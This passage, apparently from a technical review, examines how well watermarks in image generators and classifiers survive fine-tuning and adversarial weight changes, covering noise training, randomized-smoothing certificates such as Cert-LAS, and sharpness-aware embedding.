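*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared random and adversarial weight changes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the SleeperMark watermark, which appears in the model's pictures only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Random changes had to reach a magnitude of 0.009 before detection dropped noticeably, while an adversarial change did significant damage at 0.0003. That is a factor of 30, although the paper later calls the difference tenfold. The paper does not specify how the adversarial direction was scaled, so the exact ratio means little.

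Another of their tests limits the total length of the adversarial change. SleeperMark's detection rate was 99.9% at a length of 0.2, 86% at 0.4, 6% at 0.6 and zero at 0.8. For comparison, the denoiser in this version of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights, and changing every one of them by 0.009 gives a total length of 264. If the random test did change them all, its change was hundreds of times longer than the adversarial change that reduced detection to zero.

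### Where fine-tuning falls between the two

An ordinary holder of the model cannot find these adversarial directions. Gan and colleagues computed theirs from the owner's secret inputs, and Qi and colleagues trained SleeperMark's model until the owner's extractor output only zeros. Without those inputs or the extractor, a holder has to rely on fine-tuning that happens to move the weights in a direction that damages the watermark.

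Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of three marked models on four picture collections. Besides SleeperMark, they tested WatermarkDM, in which a secret prompt produces a fixed picture, and their own mark, Cert-LAS. The owner normally reads Cert-LAS with noise added to the weights, which its certificate requires, but the figures here are for reading it without noise. All the figures are detection rates at a false-positive rate of one in a million:

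| Watermark | Worst-case change of length 0.2 | Worst-case change of length 0.6 | 2,000 steps of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WatermarkDM | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| SleeperMark | 99.9% | 6% | 98.4% to 99.5% |
| Cert-LAS without noise | 0% | 0% | 98.7% to 100% |

Fine-tuning almost certainly moved the weights much further than 0.6. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 in a pilot study. With Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, the first step would change nearly every weight by about 0.00001, which moves the full set of 860 million weights a distance of 0.29. SleeperMark was still readable after two thousand steps of fine-tuning, so those steps must have moved the weights mostly in directions that hardly affect it.

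Cert-LAS shows why a watermark should not be judged by its worst direction alone. The smallest adversarial change in the test erased it completely, yet fine-tuning hardly affected it. Each adversarial attack targeted one particular watermark, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it. Although a low λ_max limits the damage from any small weight change, a high λ_max does not mean that fine-tuning will remove the watermark, because fine-tuning may never move the weights in the most damaging direction.

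Fine-tuning also differs from random noise. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports how the gradient of a new task lines up with the curvature of an old one. Multiplying the gradient by the old task's Hessian stretches each component in proportion to the curvature in its direction. If the gradient lies entirely along one special direction, the product points the same way, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For a random gradient in the million-weight example above, the cosine would be about 0.01. The measured values in four small experiments ranged from 0.59 to 0.82, so the new training evidently pushed much harder on the sharply curved directions than random noise would have. The alignment may be weaker for watermarks, because these networks were tiny compared with an image generator and their tasks had more in common than making pictures and carrying a hidden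 string.

The choice of new task also matters. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) kept the first task fixed and followed it with 30 different second tasks. Only 12 of these pushed the first task's loss above 0.2, and the final losses ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. If the curvature was the same in every run, as the paper assumes, the differences came from the direction and length of the later weight changes. A watermark that survives fine-tuning on cartoons may therefore not survive fine-tuning on something else.

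The size of the weight change depends largely on the learning rate. Gan and colleagues point out that many classifier watermarks were thought to survive fine-tuning because researchers had tested them only at low rates, such as 0.001 or 0.0001. A rate of 0.01 could erase them easily. Larger LoRA updates likewise did more damage to the watermarks in the image generators that Rebuffi and colleagues tested. When curvature dominates, doubling the distance in a given direction quadruples the rise in L_w, so a watermark that survives fine-tuning at one low learning rate may not survive a slightly higher one.

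### The rescaling objection

The argument for flat minima assumes that distance in weight space reflects how much the network's behaviour changes. But Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness can change greatly while the network computes exactly the same function.

Their main example uses networks with rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input of such a unit by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So if one layer's weights are made ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller, the network's output stays the same for every input. But the curvature along the first layer's weights falls by a factor of 100, and the curvature along the second layer's rises by a factor of 100. Rescaling by a large enough factor can therefore turn any minimum that has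 some curvature into an equivalent one that is as sharp as one likes.

Dinh and colleagues were criticising the popular explanation that neural networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima. The two versions of the network do equally well on any data, however different their sharpness, which undermines the simple form of that explanation.

This objection weakens the argument about watermarks less, because that argument concerns what happens when someone changes the weights, and the original and rescaled models respond differently to such changes. If a weight is 1, a change of 0.1 alters it by a tenth, but if rescaling has shrunk the weight to 0.1, the same change can double it or reduce it to zero. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model starts from the particular weights in the file, and the curvature at those weights affects what a step of a given size will do.

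But the holder also chooses the step size. With plain gradient descent, fine-tuning the rescaled network is equivalent to fine-tuning the original with the first layer's learning rate divided by 100 and the second layer's multiplied by 100. The holder can change these learning rates directly or rescale the layers before fine-tuning.

An owner could publish a low sharpness figure that offers no real protection. Stable Diffusion's image decoder contains normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights just before such a layer by 1,000 leaves the picture practically unchanged but makes the curvature along those weights a million times smaller. Fine-tuning at the usual learning rate would then barely affect them, and the watermark might appear very persistent until someone divided the weights by 1,000.

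Gan and colleagues measure distance relative to the length of the whole weight vector, but this doesn't solve the problem, because rescaling can enlarge one layer and shrink another. Wen and colleagues mention a 2021 version of sharpness-aware training by Kwon and colleagues that uses a different measure of distance to address it.

An attacker must keep the model useful, and limiting how far the weights move is only a substitute for that constraint. Gan and colleagues concede this about their own defence, which trains against damaging changes within a fixed distance. They use a distance limit because nobody can write down in advance how accuracy depends on the weights. After an attack, though, researchers can directly measure how much bit accuracy has fallen for a given loss of picture quality. Both measures depend only on the pictures the model produces, so rescaling the layers cannot change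 the result.

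## Training with random weight noise, and certificates

To keep L_w low when the weights change, an owner can perturb them during training. The simplest way is to add random noise to every weight, measure L_w on the noisy copy, and adjust the original so that its noisy copies carry the watermark too. Fei and colleagues did this in 2023 for generative adversarial networks (GANs) and called it wide flat minimum watermarking. Random noise can also support a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no weight change below a certain size removes the watermark. Researchers have only been able to guarantee this for changes much smaller than those fine-tuning makes.

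### Training on noisy copies

The method comes from research on catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Few-Shot Learning by Finding Flat Minima*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied networks that train on a base task and then learn new categories from a few examples. They added noise to the weights during base training to find a flat minimum, then kept later training inside the flat region. They concede that this region is fairly small, which limits how much the network can learn afterwards.

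Fei and colleagues treat carrying the watermark as the old task and fine-tuning as the new one. The analogy is imperfect because Shi and colleagues wanted to preserve performance on the old task and could keep later training inside the flat region. Someone who fine-tunes a watermarked model has no reason to stay inside that region and doesn't know where it ends.

The owner starts with a fully trained GAN and an extractor trained beforehand, much as in Stable Signature. They choose a 100-bit string, freeze the extractor and train the generator further. At each step, the training program does the following:

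1. It draws k = 4 noise vectors, δ₁ to δ₄. Each contains one random number between −b and b for every weight.
2. It adds each vector to the current weights θ, which gives four slightly different generators.
3. It has each noisy generator make pictures, reads them with the extractor, and computes the gradient of L_w.
4. It computes the gradient of the generator's ordinary training loss, L_G, at the unperturbed weights.
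5. It averages the four watermark gradients, adds the ordinary one, and updates θ. The noise is then thrown away.

The update is

θ_new = θ − (α/k) · Σ ∇L_w(θ + δ_i) − β · ∇L_G(θ),

with α = 1/4 and β = 1. L_G here includes not only the image loss but also L_w at the unperturbed weights, multiplied by 2. If the program follows the published formula exactly, the clean generator therefore counts eight times as much towards the watermark as the average of the noisy ones.

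The second-order expansion of L_w shows why this favours flat minima. The noise is as likely to push a weight up as down, so the slope term g·δ averages to zero. Each entry of δ has variance b²/3, so the average loss over many noise vectors is about

L_w(θ) + (b²/6) · tr(H).

Training on noisy copies is therefore roughly the same as adding a penalty on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. In the example of the sharp and flat valleys, the flat valley has the lower average loss when b is at least 0.06.

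In a model with a million weights, noise with b = 0.03 typically has a length of 17, but it moves the weights by only about 0.017 along any one direction. Fine-tuning can move them much further along a direction in which the watermark is fragile. Fei and colleagues write that the watermark should survive as long as the change in the weights is smaller than b. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for changes that resemble the noise, but their training doesn't guarantee it for other changes.

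### How well it worked on image generators

Fei and colleagues tested fine-tuning by training each marked generator further on its original pictures without L_w. On StyleGAN2, bit accuracy fell from 99.9% but was still above 80% after about 5,000 steps, whereas the two earlier marks had lasted only about 100. One of those earlier marks was their own previous design, which is similar but uses no weight noise, so most of the improvement probably comes from the noise. At 80% bit accuracy, a verifier who requires 74 of the 100 bits to match still recognises about 94% of pictures.

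The watermark had little effect on picture quality:

| Generator | FID without a mark | FID, earlier mark without noise | FID, noise-trained mark | Bit accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (faces) | 5.28 | 5.16 | 5.36 | 99.9% |
| StarGAN v2 (face editing) | 13.81 | 13.53 | 13.91 | 99.9% |
| CycleGAN (photographs to Monet) | 47.68 | 49.39 | 49.52 | 99.8% |
| SPADE (scenes from layouts) | 46.80 | 50.70 | 50.59 | 96.8% |

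The FID scores for CycleGAN and SPADE are rough estimates because their test sets have far fewer than the usual 50,000 images. In those two rows, nearly all of the increase in FID comes from the watermark itself, and the weight noise adds almost nothing.

StyleGAN2 benefited most from noise training. Rounding every weight to a whole number left its mark almost perfectly readable. Setting the smallest 20% of the weights to zero raised the model's FID to about 10 but left bit accuracy unchanged, while the same pruning cut the bit accuracy of the earlier mark, trained without noise, to 60%. On StarGAN v2, noise training made no clear difference to how well the mark survived rounding, pruning or added noise, but after fine-tuning, its bit accuracy was at least 20 percentage points higher than that of the earlier marks. On SPADE, bit accuracy under pruning and added noise was 20 to 30 points higher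 than with the earlier design.

The method also worked less well on two networks that restore pictures instead of generating them, one removing noise and the other increasing resolution. Fine-tuning left about 70% of the bits readable, compared with about 50% for the earlier mark, but with a 74-bit threshold the verifier would still recognise only 22% of single pictures. Picture quality also fell more here. The resolution network's PSNR dropped from 25.9 to 23.6 decibels, although the earlier mark also lowered it, to 23.9.

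### Choosing the amount of noise

The results depend heavily on b. Fei and colleagues used 1.0 for StyleGAN2 and 0.03 for every other model. The gap is smaller in effect than it looks, because StyleGAN2 stores its weights at roughly unit size and scales them down when it runs. The same b can therefore be a small disturbance in one network and a very large one in another, which is the rescaling problem in practice.

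They varied b on StyleGAN2 while keeping k at 4:

| Noise limit b | Bit accuracy before fine-tuning | Bit accuracy after | FID of marked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 64.6% | 5.28 |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 5.48 |
| 1.0 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 5.36 |
| 3.0 | 97.1% | 72.4% | 5.51 |
| 5.0 | 95.7% | 61.5% | 8.10 |
| 10.0 | 94.5% | 58.1% | 11.60 |

Too little noise leaves the minimum narrow, while too much weakens the watermark before any attack and makes it fade faster during fine-tuning. The watermark was less persistent with b = 10 than with b = 0.1. Fei and colleagues found that heavy noise changed the overall distribution of the generator's weights. They suspect this enlarges the gradients during fine-tuning, so the weights leave the flat region sooner.

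The first three rows are identical before fine-tuning, so to choose b, an owner has to fine-tune their own model and measure how much of the watermark survives. Drawing more noise vectors hardly helped. At b = 1.0, going from k = 4 to k = 16 raised bit accuracy after fine-tuning only from 80.4% to 81.4%, although it quadrupled the number of noisy generators at every step.

### From random noise to a guarantee

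A year earlier, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, had used noise to prove a guarantee for black-box watermarks in image classifiers under the worst weight change of a given length. Let f(θ) be the share of secret inputs to which a suspect model with weights θ gives the owner's chosen label. Proving directly that f stays high near θ is very hard for a large network, so they changed the watermark test.

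In the new test, the verifier makes many copies of the suspect model, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each copy, measures f on each one, and takes the median. Other researchers had developed this technique, called randomized smoothing, to protect classifiers from small malicious changes to their input images. Bansal and colleagues applied it to the weights.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the released weights. If someone moves the weights by a distance ε, the new copies form a cloud of the same shape whose centre has shifted by ε. When ε is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap so much that the scores in one can't be very different from the scores in the other. More exactly, suppose a share p of the original copies score below some value y. After the move, the share scoring below y is at most

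Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The median stays at or above y as long as this share is less than half, which means that p must be less than Φ(−ε/σ).

To find the guarantee for a weight change of length σ, the owner sorts the scores of the noisy copies and takes the score 16% of the way up from the bottom, because Φ(−1) is about 0.16. No change of length σ or less, in any direction, can bring the median score below this value. For changes of length 2σ and 3σ, the owner takes the scores 2.3% and 0.13% of the way up. Bansal and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, so even if every copy scored perfectly, the guarantee could not extend much beyond 3σ.

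The proof needs no second-order approximation and makes no assumption about the shape of L_w, but it covers only a short distance. In a model with a million weights, noise with σ = 1 has a typical length of 1,000, while the guarantee covers worst-case moves of only about 1 to 3, because the noise moves the weights only about that far in any single direction.

A guarantee is useful only if the noisy copies of the model score well, so the owner has to train the model for this. At each step on the secret inputs, Bansal and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noise levels rising to σ = 1, with 100 random draws at each level, but they added no noise when training on ordinary pictures. Training took about twice the usual computation and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise extended the guarantee but lowered accuracy further,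 and at σ = 1.5 training failed under the same settings.

### How far the guarantee reaches

For a CIFAR-10 classifier whose secret inputs are pictures with text printed over them, the guarantee held up to a distance of about 1. Bansal and colleagues also looked for the change of each length that did the most damage to the classifier's ordinary accuracy:

| Distance moved | Guaranteed watermark accuracy | Ordinary accuracy after the most damaging move found |
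|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 76.2% |
| 1.0 | 51% | 67.1% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 56.1% |
| 1.8 | none | 8.4% |

They conclude that a guarantee beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, since a model at that distance can be no better than an untrained one, and that a certified distance of about 1 is substantial. This reasoning holds only for a change to the weights chosen to ruin the classifier. Fine-tuning moves the weights much further and leaves the classifier working well. In their measurements on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data moved the weights by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.9 at 0.001. After ten passes, the distances were 8.5 and 45.7. They estimate that an attacker leaves the guaranteed region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass.

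The length of the weight change can also be large when each individual change is tiny. If every weight in a million-weight model changes by 0.001, the length is 1. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* that this method gives no meaningful guarantee in large networks under some other measures of distance, such as those that depend mostly on the largest change to any one weight. They propose a different kind of smoothing to avoid the problem.

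The mark often survived well outside the guaranteed region. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the noisy test still gave 100% at both learning rates. But on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the higher rate removed the mark. Distillation, in which the attacker trains on labels supplied by the stolen model, also brought the noisy test to zero on every dataset when the attacker used a learning rate of 0.1 and penalised large weights.

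The noisy and ordinary tests failed against different attacks. When an attacker replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers and retrained only that layer, the noisy test failed after 32 seconds, while the ordinary test still gave 100%. Fine-tuning all the layers defeated the ordinary test in 99 seconds, but the noisy test still gave 96%. Both attacks improved the classifier's accuracy because the attacker trained on new data. None of the 11 attacks in this series defeated both tests within an hour, so an owner who can get the suspect's weights should run both.

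The guarantee covers only missed detections. The theorem doesn't prove that an unrelated model would score low. Bansal and colleagues assume this, which is reasonable when the secret labels are wrong or arbitrary.

### Why noise-trained classifier marks sometimes do worse

Gan and colleagues also trained classifier watermarks with this kind of noise, then tested them against six removal attacks, including aggressive fine-tuning. On average, the attacks weakened these watermarks more than ordinary ones for every combination of image dataset and secret input in the main results. This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who describe their watermark as more resistant than earlier ones.

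Much of the disagreement arises because the groups used different tests. Gan and colleagues assumed that the owner can only query the suspect model, so they didn't run the noisy test. The 100% scores after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 came only from that test. Without it, the mark of Bansal and colleagues did poorly in Bansal's own CIFAR-10 fine-tuning experiments too, finishing at 9.4% against 17.2% for an ordinary mark at the lower learning rate, and at 10.9% against 14.1% at the higher rate. It did better than the ordinary mark on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and under some kinds of distillation.

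Gan and colleagues criticise earlier experiments, including those of Bansal and colleagues, for using low learning rates. Gan and colleagues started at 0.05, but the two groups' learning rates are not directly comparable because Bansal and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's step, while Gan and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum. An attack using Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 is not weak if it moves the weights by 20 in one pass.

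The poor results may not be entirely due to the noise. Gan and colleagues' defence, which trains against damaging weight changes instead of random ones, also did worse than ordinary training until they changed how the network normalises its internal signals when it processes secret inputs. If the noise-trained watermarks lacked this correction, they may have failed for the same reason. The amount of noise could matter too, since on StyleGAN2 the wrong noise level b made the watermark less persistent than almost no noise did.

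Fei and colleagues got clear gains without any noisy test, so noise training can make a watermark more persistent. But the gains on GANs came with b chosen for the model, and the classifier results suggest that simply adding noise may weaken the watermark.

### Cert-LAS: a certificate for text-to-image models

Qi and colleagues extended certificates to diffusion models with Cert-LAS, where LAS stands for layer-adaptive smoothing. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a watermark that needs no secret trigger. The owner keeps a private, frozen copy of the original model and uses it as a classifier. To classify a picture, the owner adds noise to it and has the model predict that noise twice, once with the prompt "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog". The classifier picks the prompt that gives the smaller error.

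The owner then trains the denoiser of the model they plan to release, aiming for this classifier to give its pictures of cats a 55% probability of "dog" and 45% of "cat". A second loss keeps the pictures structurally similar to the original model's, so people still see ordinary cats. FID rose from 25.23 to 25.91, close to SleeperMark's 25.85.

Fine-tuning changes some layers much more than others, so adding equal noise to every weight would not reflect how the weights actually change. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the unmarked model on six picture collections and measured how far each layer's weights moved. The layers ranked similarly across collections. Many of the layers that moved most were normalisation layers, especially in the half of the denoiser that rebuilds detail, and some were layers that connect the picture to the prompt. The layers that encode the current denoising step hardly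 moved.

They define a layer's sensitivity, LFS(l), as its average change per weight divided by the mean across layers, and give layer l noise with standard deviation

σ_l = σ_u · LFS(l) · √( Σ d_j / Σ d_j·LFS(j)² ),

where d_j is the number of weights in layer j. The square root keeps the total amount of noise the same as if every weight had received noise of size σ_u, which they set to 0.01. The owner thus trains the mark to tolerate larger changes in the layers that users are most likely to change.

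Averaging over many noisy copies of such a large model takes a lot of computation. Early in training the copies give nearly identical gradients, so Qi and colleagues begin with one copy and double the number at regular intervals up to a maximum. This cut training from 9.4 hours to 2.2 hours on four processors.

### What the Cert-LAS theorem requires

To check a suspect model, the verifier adds the layer-adaptive noise to its weights many times, generates cat pictures from the noisy copies, and measures how often the private classifier calls them dogs. They do the same with an unmarked reference model, then use a t-test to decide whether the suspect's rate is significantly higher. In the default setting the reference scores 12.5%, and the suspect must exceed 42.6%. (The paper's formula uses one symbol both for the class in the prompt and for the class that the verifier counts, but the reported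 rates make sense only if the verifier counts the wrong class.)

The theorem measures a weight change δ in units of the noise:

R = √( Σ ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l² ),

where δ_l is the part of the change that falls in layer l. A given change therefore counts for less in a layer that received more noise. The verification is certain to succeed if

Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − R) > τ.

Here τ is the 42.6% threshold, s_0 = 0, s_1, s_2, … are possible scores in increasing order, and P_j is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the released model scores at least s_j. The left side is the lowest average score the suspect could have after a change of size R.

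For example, using a single score level, suppose at least 99% of noisy copies score 90% or more. After a change of R = 1, at least 91% of them still do, so the average score is at least 82%. The guarantee holds until the lowest possible average falls to the threshold, at an R of about 2.4.

The guarantee applies only if the verifier has the suspect's weights, the owner's noise levels, the private classifier, the reference model and a reliable upper bound on the reference model's score. Qi and colleagues envisage a trusted authority that obtains the weights through a legal process. The owner can't let anyone substitute another classifier, because Qi and colleagues couldn't detect the mark with any replacement they tried. An authority that can only query the model can still look for the mark, but without the guarantee.

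Cert-LAS had a certified radius of 1.48, compared with 0.81 when every layer received the same noise. With 20% more noise, its radius rose to 1.68, while the radius for equal noise fell to 0.45. Part of this gap arises because training with equal noise didn't embed the mark properly. At the standard noise level, verification with equal noise succeeded in only 81% of trials on an unattacked model, compared with 100% for Cert-LAS.

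### A guarantee shorter than one training step

The radius of 1.48 is a larger number than the distances that Bansal and colleagues certified, but it is in different units. With noise of 0.01 on each weight, R = 1.48 corresponds to an ordinary length of about 0.015. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one step of ordinary full fine-tuning, since the first step with Adam has a length of about 0.29. That is at least 29 in the theorem's units, or about 20 times the certified radius.

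The watermark lasts much longer than the certificate guarantees. The noisy test still detected it in at least 99.1% of cases after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on each of four image datasets. The watermark also survived LoRA and two other common ways of personalising a model. In versions built on two newer generators, SDXL and Sana, the detection rate was at least 98.8%.

It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the noise. SleeperMark, which comes with no certificate, survived the same full fine-tuning almost as well. In these fine-tuning tests, Qi and colleagues compare Cert-LAS with other marks but not with the same cat-and-dog mark trained without noise. The mark may persist mainly because ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes whatever makes the classifier lean towards "dog".

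Noise helps more clearly against deliberate attacks on the mark. The adversarial change of length 0.2 erased Cert-LAS when it was read without noise, but detection in the noisy test stayed at 100%. At a length of 0.8, more than 50 times the certified distance, detection was still 96.5%. The stricter test that the theorem covers succeeded in 67% of trials at that length. The attacker trained the model until the private classifier gave the right answer, and the description of that training doesn't include noise. An attacker who also averaged over noisy copies would probably do more damage.

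The certified test requires the suspect model's weights, and the owner has the originals, so a verifier could subtract one from the other. Two independently trained models with 860 million weights would never end up within 0.015 of each other, so wherever the guarantee applies, the subtraction would be enough to prove copying. A thief could defeat the subtraction by rescaling some layers, but this also takes the model outside the certified region. It can disrupt the noisy test too, because noise of a fixed size overwhelms a layer whose weights have been made a hundred times smaller. The verifier would first have to work out the rescaling and reverse it.

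## Training against one gradient-ascent step

Random noise rarely moves the weights far in the few directions where L_w rises most steeply. The owner has the string and the extractor, so they can compute the gradient of L_w, move the weights along it to damage the watermark, and train the watermark to work at the new weights too. The method comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which researchers at Google designed to make image classifiers more accurate on new images. Gan and colleagues adapted it to black-box watermarks in classifiers and made most of them far more persistent, but only with a correction to how the network normalises its internal signals.

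### The worst weights within reach

Ordinary training minimises L(θ), the loss at the current weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of those weights:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + δ).

The original justification for sharpness-aware training is a theorem that bounds a network's loss on new data by the highest training loss within distance ρ of its weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. A watermark owner doesn't need the theorem, because fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to some θ + δ, and the owner already wants the watermark loss to be low throughout the neighbourhood of θ.

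In the earlier example of a sharp and a flat valley, the new objective favours the flat one only when ρ is above about 0.03, so a very small ρ gives little protection.

### One step up, then one step down

Finding the true maximum over millions of weights at every training step would take far too long. Foret and colleagues approximate the loss near θ by a straight slope, L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at θ. Among all moves of length ρ, the one that raises g·δ most points in the same direction as g:

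δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖.

For each batch of data, the training program computes g, moves the weights uphill by δ, and computes the gradient again. It then returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient there:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ + δ),

where η is the learning rate. Each update needs two gradient computations, so training takes about twice as long. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs make twice as many passes through the data. SAM still did better, for example cutting one network's error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. It also flattened the loss. In a similar network, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

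It may seem odd to compute a gradient at one point and apply it at another. The second-order expansion gives

∇L(θ + δ) ≈ g + ρ · Hg / ‖g‖.

The extra term contains the Hessian H, so it tends to be largest where the loss curves most sharply. It is also the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM approximately minimises L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, the loss plus a penalty on the size of its gradient.

In the two-valley example, ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 settles at the bottom of either valley. SAM with ρ = 0.1 overshoots. In the sharp valley, the weight swings between two points 0.1 on either side of the minimum, where the loss is 0.5. In the flat valley, it swings only 0.002 to each side. If the sharp valley is too narrow for the larger swing, the weight leaves it.

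### Where one step falls short

The direction of δ depends on θ, so the exact gradient of L(θ + δ) includes a term for how δ changes with θ. Foret and colleagues leave this term out to save computation. This hardly changed the direction of the updates in the first half of training, but the directions differed more near convergence. The missing term is roughly proportional to ρ²/‖g‖, so it grows as the gradient shrinks. Leaving it out still gave a lower test error in their experiment, and they could not explain why.

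The straight-slope approximation also weakens near convergence, because the slope is then small and curvature matters more. Foret and colleagues compared training runs that took one ascent step per update with runs that took several. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, one step raised the training error by 0.17 percentage points and five steps raised it by 2.26. The trained models had a test error of 2.77% in both cases, so one step was enough for their purpose. It may not be enough to protect a watermark, because further training might erase the mark by moving in a damaging direction that the search missed.

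Taking more steps does not necessarily solve this. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around a classifier during SAM training. They found that the gradient after one ascent step, when applied at the original weights, points closer to the highest nearby loss than the original gradient does. But this direction is often inaccurate, and its accuracy varies a lot during training. After several steps, the path may have curved so far that the final gradient is misleading at the original weights. They showed this multi-step problem on a two-dimensional test function, so it is less certain how much it matters in large networks.

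XSAM measures the loss in several directions within a plane, chooses the direction where the loss is highest, and moves the weights away from it. It repeats this search occasionally, because the best direction changes slowly. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, training took 2.39 hours with XSAM and 2.35 hours with SAM. An owner could apply the same search to L_w.

### Perturbing the watermark loss alone

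SAM computes the whole training loss at perturbed weights. The owner of a watermarked model can instead compute only the watermark loss L_w there, and the main task's loss at the original weights. The main task doesn't need this protection, since anyone who fine-tunes the model will train it to keep working. Flattening the main loss might even help an attacker, who could then move the weights further before the model got noticeably worse.

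De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024), in *WaterMAS*, use the opposite approach for a white-box watermark. They write the pixel values of a small image into randomly chosen weights, which they freeze. They then train the rest of the network so that its task loss is low but rises steeply if the frozen weights change. An attacker can still overwrite the mark, but doing so should damage the model. This would not protect a mark in a model's output, because that mark can disappear even if the frozen weights stay the same.

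Gan and colleagues call their version for black-box marks adversarial parametric perturbation (APP). Its objective is

min_θ [ L_c(θ) + α · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖} L_w(θ + δ) ],

where L_c is the classification loss on ordinary pictures and L_w is the loss on the secret inputs, which the classifier should give the owner's chosen label. The constant α sets the weight of the watermark and ε sets the length of the perturbation. Unlike the ρ in SAM, this length is relative to ‖θ‖, the length of the whole weight vector, because a suitable absolute distance varies between networks.

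At each update, the program does the following:

1. It takes 128 ordinary pictures and computes the gradient of L_c at θ.
2. It takes 64 secret inputs and computes g_w, the gradient of L_w at θ.
3. It moves the weights to θ + δ, where δ = ε‖θ‖ · g_w / ‖g_w‖.
4. It computes the gradient of L_w there and multiplies it by α.
5. It adds this to the gradient from step 1, returns to θ, and takes an ordinary training step with the sum.

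Steps 2 and 4 also use 64 ordinary pictures to normalise the network's internal signals. Only the watermark loss needs a second gradient computation.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, α was 0.01 and ε was 0.02, so each perturbation was 2% as long as the weight vector. Gan and colleagues had measured a much larger change in the weights during fine-tuning. The perturbation's direction is more damaging, which makes up for much of the difference but not all. The training does not guarantee that the watermark will survive fine-tuning, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks.

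### Six attempts to remove the mark

Gan and colleagues trained each classifier from scratch on 80% of the training pictures and gave the attacker the other 20%. They tested three kinds of secret input: ordinary pictures with the word "TEST" added, ordinary pictures with a fixed pattern of random noise added, and photographs of house numbers, which are unrelated to the classifier's categories. Trigger success is the share of these inputs that the classifier gives the owner's label, excluding any that truly belong to that category.

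All six attacks use clean pictures:

- Fine-tuning trains the whole network for 30 passes, starting at a fairly high learning rate of 0.05.
- Fine-pruning first removes 90% of the units that respond least to clean pictures in one late layer, then fine-tunes the rest.
- Adversarial neuron pruning removes units that are unusually sensitive to weight changes.
- Neural attention distillation uses a fine-tuned copy of the network to guide further training.
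- Mode connectivity repair trains a path through weight space between the marked network and a fine-tuned copy, then picks a network along it.
- Neural network laundering tries to reconstruct the secret trigger, resets the units that respond to it, and fine-tunes the network.

With the "TEST" trigger, success began above 98% in every case. After the attacks it was as follows, averaged over three training runs:

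| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary embedding | CIFAR-10, APP | ImageNet subset, ordinary embedding | ImageNet subset, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 96.6% | 22.2% | 57.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 74.6% | 98.4% | 9.3% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 25.3% | 99.6% | 43.9% | 98.6% |
| Neural attention distillation | 48.1% | 90.8% | 4.4% | 32.0% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 16.6% | 84.7% | 12.5% | 71.9% |
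| Neural network laundering | 21.0% | 68.6% | 28.1% | 79.4% |

APP did better in every row, but the results are weaker on the ImageNet subset, which has 100 categories and larger, more varied pictures. The perturbation size ε in these runs is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.01 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix.

A mark can still be detectable when its score is low. An unmarked classifier would presumably classify very few of these "TEST" pictures as aeroplanes, so a verifier who sent 100 of them and had 17 classified as aeroplanes would still have strong evidence. By that standard, the ordinary "TEST" mark survived all six attacks on CIFAR-10. APP leaves a much larger margin, which matters if the owner has few secret inputs or a thief attacks more than once.

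The mark that used random noise did much worse. On CIFAR-10, APP raised its trigger success after fine-tuning from 28% to 67%, but distillation reduced it to 24% and laundering to 3%. On the ImageNet subset, its trigger success was 12% after fine-pruning and 1% after laundering. On CIFAR-100, where APP preserved 97% of the "TEST" mark after fine-tuning, fine-pruning reduced the noise mark to 9%, compared with 10% for ordinary embedding.

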